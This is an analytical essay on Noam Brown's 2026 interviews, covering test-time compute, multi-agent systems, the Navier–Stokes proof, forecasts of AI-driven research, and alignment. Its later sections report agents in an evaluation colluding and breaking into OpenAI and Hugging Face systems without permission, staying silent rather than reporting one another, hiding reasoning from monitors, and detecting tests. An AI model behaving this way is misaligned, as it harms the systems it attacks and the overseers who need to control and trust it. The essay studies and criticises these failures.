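The GPQA analysis shows only a correlation, and larger models also cost more to run, so the result does not mean that longer thinking caused half the progress. When the researchers considered only the seven record-setting models, controlling for cost made no difference to the trend, but seven models are too few to settle the question.

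### How far a projection can be trusted

Brown's plan for safety testing depends on predicting results at budgets that evaluators cannot afford. He argues that this is feasible because benchmark scores follow a visible upward trend, without a sudden jump. He told No Priors that there had been little research on such projections and that the subject would make a great paper.

Projecting a short distance seems reasonable if the curve is still rising steadily. Projecting from $100 to $10 million is much harder because it spans five tenfold increases, and none of the extensions in the table covers even three. If a model scored 50% on FrontierMath and gained 11.7 points with each tenfold increase, five increases would take it to 108.5%. The curve must flatten before then, but the cheap runs may not show where.

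Projections can also be too low. A benchmark's smooth curve averages many tasks, and a model may fail an individual task every time until its budget is large enough. A safety evaluator may care about just one task, such as designing a particular weapon. If every $100 run at that task fails, the evaluator has no trend from which to project results at larger budgets.

For now, evaluators can treat a curve that is still rising at their spending limit as a warning that the model can do more, but they should not rely on it to predict an exact score at $10 million. They could test their prediction methods by trying to predict the results of their most expensive runs from the cheaper ones alone.

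### Spending compute in parallel

Brown now works on multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model share a task and exchange messages. In *Noam Brown* (2026), he described them to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a way to use test-time compute in parallel. If a single agent keeps thinking for longer, it eventually takes too long to be useful. A team can finish sooner, but it uses more compute in total because no single agent has all the context.

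Brown considers GPT-5.6 OpenAI's first model with a true multi-agent system. Its Ultra mode uses four agents by default. In *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说* (林, 2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, Brown says that four agents can finish some benchmarks in half the time. Four agents each working half as long use twice the compute, so the user pays twice as much. Sixteen agents offer a similar trade-off between speed and compute, with slightly lower efficiency.

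The benefit of using many agents depends on how easily they can divide the work. Brown considers web research ideal because agents can read different sources at the same time. Mathematics also divides fairly well. He doubts that 10,000 agents would write a better novel, just as 10,000 people probably wouldn't.

Independent attempts are a simpler way to use compute in parallel. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the effect of splitting the budget for one long run among ten shorter runs and counting a success in any of them. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with the budget split. The runs could not share discoveries, and such sharing is the main advantage a multi-agent system might add.

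Many such systems have a fixed hierarchy. A coordinator divides the task and gives each part to a subordinate, which reports back when it finishes. The subordinates usually cannot talk to each other. If an instruction is unclear, a subordinate must either stop and ask the coordinator or guess.

Brown's team gives agents a few basic tools and lets the agents work out how to use them. The main tool lets any agent send a message into another's context at any time. Brown compares the result to people working together on Slack. Hierarchies have formed without anyone designing them, with some agents acting like middle managers. But OpenAI does train the agents to cooperate and gives them some guidance on communication, and the models have also learned about organisations from human writing.

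### The Navier–Stokes run

The largest public demonstration came in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it does not always do so. Under a smooth external force, a fluid that starts at rest can form a shrinking, stretching vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

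The work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. Divided evenly among 10,000 agents, that is about 13 million tokens and 270 messages each, or one message for every 48,000 tokens.

OpenAI told reporters that the solution cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. The actual cost may differ because OpenAI used an unreleased model.

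OpenAI's researchers also steered the work. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. A separate team of nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and assigned more agents to it. They later used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to others, and they switched to a newer version of the model partway through.

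Scientific American reported that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that information about their work had reached OpenAI before the company sent its prompt. The dispute raised the question of whether OpenAI had drawn on data from the pair's use of its products. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its public release and that nobody accessed specific user data, but it could not rule out that such data, once de-identified, may have helped improve its models.

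Brown told Patel that he would give the multi-agent system less than 10% of the credit. In 林's translation, he attributes the result mainly to a very strong general model that OpenAI could run for a long time and in parallel. Brown works on multi-agent systems, so he has little obvious reason to play them down. But the figure is a judgement, because nobody has run the same model on the problem with one agent or with 1,000.

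His own examples show how much depends on that comparison. If every fourfold increase in agents doubled the speed, 10,000 agents would be 100 times faster than one, and a single agent would have needed about a year. If the speed rose in proportion to the number of agents, a single agent would have needed about a century. Both estimates assume that one agent could have found the proof at all.

Brown said a full set of comparisons at this scale would cost too much. He suggested testing teams of 64, 128 and 256 agents to find the trend, but a team of 10,000 would be about 39 times as large as the biggest of those.

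## Forecasts, automated AI research and alignment, 2026

Brown expected AI to solve its first Millennium Prize problem in about 2028, so the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 surprised him too. He based his forecast on a rule of thumb that each year models can solve math problems that would take a person about ten times as long as the hardest ones they could solve the year before.

许, in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese summary of Brown's September interview with Patel, gives his four data points. A problem from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, takes a person about 5 seconds. One from the harder MATH benchmark takes about a minute, an AIME problem about 10 minutes and an Olympiad problem about 100. OpenAI reached Olympiad level in July 2025. Extending the rule from there gives these figures, assuming a 40-hour working week:

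| Date | Human time for the hardest problems models can solve |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 100 minutes |
| July 2026 | 17 hours |
| July 2027 | 170 hours, or about a month of work |
| July 2028 | 1,700 hours, or about ten months of work |

Alex Wei of the Olympiad team had estimated that a mathematical research result takes about 1,500 hours, a length the rule reaches in mid-2028. *三个月后的AI有多猛，连顶尖研究员都不敢预测了* (小小, 2026), another Chinese account of the interview, reports that Brown thought a prize solution was unlikely in 2026, probably still too early to expect in 2027, and possible in 2028.

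When the proof arrived, the rule allowed for problems that take a person about 24 hours. If Navier–Stokes counts as a 1,500-hour problem, growth since the Olympiad was more than 300-fold a year. The true number of hours is unknown but probably far higher, since mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades without settling it.

The rule also leaves out the inference budget, an omission Brown criticises in benchmark tables. A run with 10,000 agents is not directly comparable with a model taking an exam, so some of the jump came from using more compute. Later results suggest that extra compute does not explain all of it. In October 2026 OpenAI published work on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average compute at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

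The proof came earlier than Brown forecast, so his forecast was too cautious, but this one proof is too little evidence to estimate a new growth rate. Brown told Patel that one researcher on the Navier–Stokes project used to feel able to predict AI progress 12 months ahead and would now try to predict only three months ahead.

Brown is unsure whether mathematics will follow Go, where DeepMind's programs went from beating the European champion to far surpassing every human player in about a year. *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜* (程, 2026), a partial transcript of the interview, gives his reasoning. A Go program that plays itself always has an opponent of equal strength, but a language model needs problems to practise on and learns nothing from one it can solve in a second. Progress could slow if developers run out of hard enough problems. Brown said OpenAI had not reached that point, and he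 believed there were ways around it.

### What the public sees

In August 2026 Brown said that OpenAI announces mathematics results when they would change people's views of progress. The announcements are therefore a selected sample, which shows what models can do at their best but not how often they fail. The October release gives a better idea of the failure rate. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 major open problems, so the 372 results cover 9% of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, which is an extraordinary number of major open problems but only about 6% of the problems it tried.

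Brown's tests for AGI go beyond mathematics. In *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, an edited interview from The Transcript Desk, he discusses measures such as writing a novel or doing tasks that take a person a year. In July 2026 he compared GPT-5.6 with research interns.

Brown tests new models by having them build poker programs. He told No Priors in June that models had made the algorithms from his doctorate about 1,000 times faster. When he asked them for an algorithm better than his or anyone else's, they could not produce one even with a lot of time. Brown says they lack research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. He expected this to improve, perhaps suddenly, as coding and mathematics had. He said he would not be surprised if a model could reproduce his entire thesis in one attempt within six months to a year.

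### How much faster AI research could go

In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Brown thinks a gradual version has begun. Models already speed up parts of a researcher's job, and the parts they don't speed up then limit the overall pace. He expects those bottlenecks to shrink over time.

Mathematics is an imperfect guide to automated AI research because mathematicians mostly need to think, while AI researchers also need chips and time for experiments. Brown was already worried about this limit in 2025, and because of it he doubts that research will become a hundred times faster overnight. He considers even a threefold speed-up enormous, since it would fit three years of already rapid progress into one. He calls threefold a rough guess and does not rule out 1.5-fold or tenfold.

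A standard formula shows what separates these guesses. Suppose AI makes a share *f* of research time *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is then

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With *s* set at 100, the results are:

| Share of research time that becomes 100 times faster | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 34% | 1.5 times |
| 67% | 3 times |
| 91% | 10 times |

Brown's uncertainty is therefore about how much research time AI cannot shorten. A hundredfold speedup would require every part of the work, including the training runs, to become a hundred times faster.

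The formula assumes that researchers keep running the same experiments, but better ideas might let them run fewer. Patel asked how much progress OpenAI would lose if it had a hundredth of its computing power but employed all the smartest people in the world. By 许's account, Brown said it would lose a lot but would not be a hundred times slower. That answer implies that good thinking can replace some experiments, which makes large speed-ups more plausible than the table suggests.

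Brown also thinks poor research taste may matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Founding a new branch of mathematics requires someone to decide which questions are interesting. An AI researcher can often try to improve something measurable, such as how well a model predicts text or how much data it needs to learn.

According to figures OpenAI has published, its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). This measures labour, so it doesn't show that research has become three times faster. In the same article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns of the risks and hopes for a slowdown.

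### Faster and slower forecasts

Paul Christiano once led OpenAI's alignment work and recently joined its board. Speaking as a private citizen, he estimated a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year unless developers slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His main near-term worry is that automation will rapidly increase the quantity and quality of the labour that goes into AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

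Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower change. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years at 10–20%. In this scenario, AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and might make ten years of progress in six months. His median date for full automation is 2040.

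Ten years of progress in six months would be a 20-fold speed-up. At Brown's threefold speed-up, six months would bring a year and a half of progress. He shares Erdil's doubt that software alone can drive an explosion, but he has not given a probability for the extreme case, so his view could be compatible with a substantial risk of it.

According to Mowshowitz, Christiano and Patel also discussed why revenue growth was slowing even though METR had found that the pace of AI progress had doubled. A doubling would be within the range Brown considers possible, but it could have causes other than automated research.

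### The Hugging Face incident

Faster research leaves less time to correct problems with alignment, the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. If a slightly misaligned model helps to build its successor, the misalignment may grow. Brown gave the hypothetical example of a model that is 99.9% aligned producing one that is 99.8% aligned. He wants each generation to be better aligned than the last, but said he did not know how to guarantee it.

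In 2025 Brown was optimistic about AI systems whose reasoning people could read and steer, but in September 2026 he sounded much less confident. That summer, OpenAI discovered that agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had cooperated without permission and broken into computer systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI slowed development of frontier models while it strengthened safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

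About 1,000 agents took part, but Brown blames the models themselves rather than the use of many agents. In 林's translation, he says the models were misaligned and pursued a badly chosen reward. If training rewards only a completed task and offers no safe way to give up, it can reinforce breaking the rules. Patel asked why no agent had reported the others. Brown answered that reporting would have earned an agent nothing and got in the way of its reward.

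However, 小小 notes that OpenAI's records include some agents that refused to attack public systems. The same kind of training evidently allowed different choices, which reward alone does not explain.

Brown also blames people for underestimating the models. Most measures of alignment had looked good, and the team had not taken the few that gave warnings seriously enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company's view changed too. It first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

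Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this still falls short. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he argues that the company wrongly treats the problem as "mostly prosaic", and complains that its report includes almost none of the models' reasoning. He also points out that an OpenAI team saw agents communicating several times, including in late May, and chose not to stop the work or alert senior staff. Brown's admission that people underestimated the models fits these events, but it doesn't explain why the team didn't tell senior staff what it had seen.

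Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to the word "misaligned". They argue that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour, and neglect the test environment and management's decisions, may end up making the company's defence for it. Brown's explanation is open to this objection, but it also gives the critics some of their evidence. OpenAI chose the reward and had left chain-of-thought monitoring off during the evaluation, and Brown says the monitoring would have exposed the activity sooner.

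The incident also weakens a reassurance Brown gave in June, when he told No Priors he was comforted that researchers at all the leading laboratories seemed to understand what was at stake. The staff who saw the agents communicating may well have understood the risks in general, and they still let the work continue. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026). Departures would put pressure on the companies, but they could also remove the people most likely to raise the next alarm.

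### Training agents to cooperate

OpenAI trains agents to help one another, but in the Hugging Face case it intended each agent to work alone. Brown and his colleagues suspect that the agents had encountered other agents only in cooperative settings during training, and so cooperated in this case too.

He still defends the practice because he thinks the alternative, training agents as rivals that deceive each other, could be worse. If 1,000 agents cooperate fully, developers have one alignment problem instead of 1,000. Most people at OpenAI are more cautious, because highly cooperative agents might form a group that is harder to control. Brown said the company had not settled the question and that he was not fully persuaded by his colleagues' concern.

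Having one problem to solve also means a single failure can spread everywhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that when one copy of a model becomes misaligned in a particular situation, other copies are likely to become misaligned too. Cooperation is therefore an advantage only if developers can make the shared goals reliable, and the incident suggests they cannot yet.

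Brown also leaves out an option between making agents partners and making them rivals. Developers could reward agents both for working together on a task and for reporting those that break the rules. Brown says the 1,000 agents stayed silent because reporting earned them nothing, which is a reason to try this. It would not fully solve the problem, since agents might learn to make false reports or hide their actions from one another.

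### Penalties and hidden reasoning

Brown considers readable chains of thought the best case for safety, because researchers can see what a model is considering before it acts. But if they see something bad and penalise it, the model may stop writing it down and still do it. He says every intervention based on a chain of thought puts a little pressure on the model to hide its reasoning.

Brown said his colleagues at OpenAI had seen signs that their models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor, and that they were still looking for the causes. Training pressure is one possible cause. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, warned about less readable reasoning in *Red Alert* (September 2026). Brown's account is a reason to take that warning seriously.

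After the incident, OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training, evaluation and deployment of its frontier models. Brown thinks monitoring and secure test environments can provide more time but cannot replace alignment. Models' training data includes text about chain-of-thought monitoring, so a sufficiently capable model might learn to keep harmful plans out of its chain of thought.

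### How anyone would know

Tests of behaviour have a similar weakness. Brown described an experiment in which researchers gave a model a mathematics problem and left the answer in a folder to see whether it would cheat. The model concluded that the folder looked like a trap and did not open it. An honest model would also have left the folder closed, so the researchers could not tell from the result whether the model was honest or had merely recognised the test.

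He would like test environments that a model cannot distinguish from real use, but building them becomes harder as models improve. He also thinks, according to 许, that the rate of cheating or scheming in evaluations must be at or near zero and that 1% is too high. At 1%, a team of 10,000 agents would contain about 100 that cheat. If failures spread between copies, as the Cooperative AI Foundation fears, an average of 1% could also mean that most teams behave perfectly while a few contain many agents that cheat.

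Brown and Patel discussed the possibility that a laboratory might stop releasing its best models because they were so valuable for its own research. Outsiders would then have less chance to find problems, and the company would gain an advantage over everyone else. Brown acknowledged that mathematicians outside OpenAI already lacked access to models that could solve open problems in their field. He called this an unfair advantage and said he did not know how to weigh the trade-offs.

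Patel ended by asking how anyone would know that a superintelligent system was aligned. Brown said that researchers still need to work out how to know this and how to measure it.
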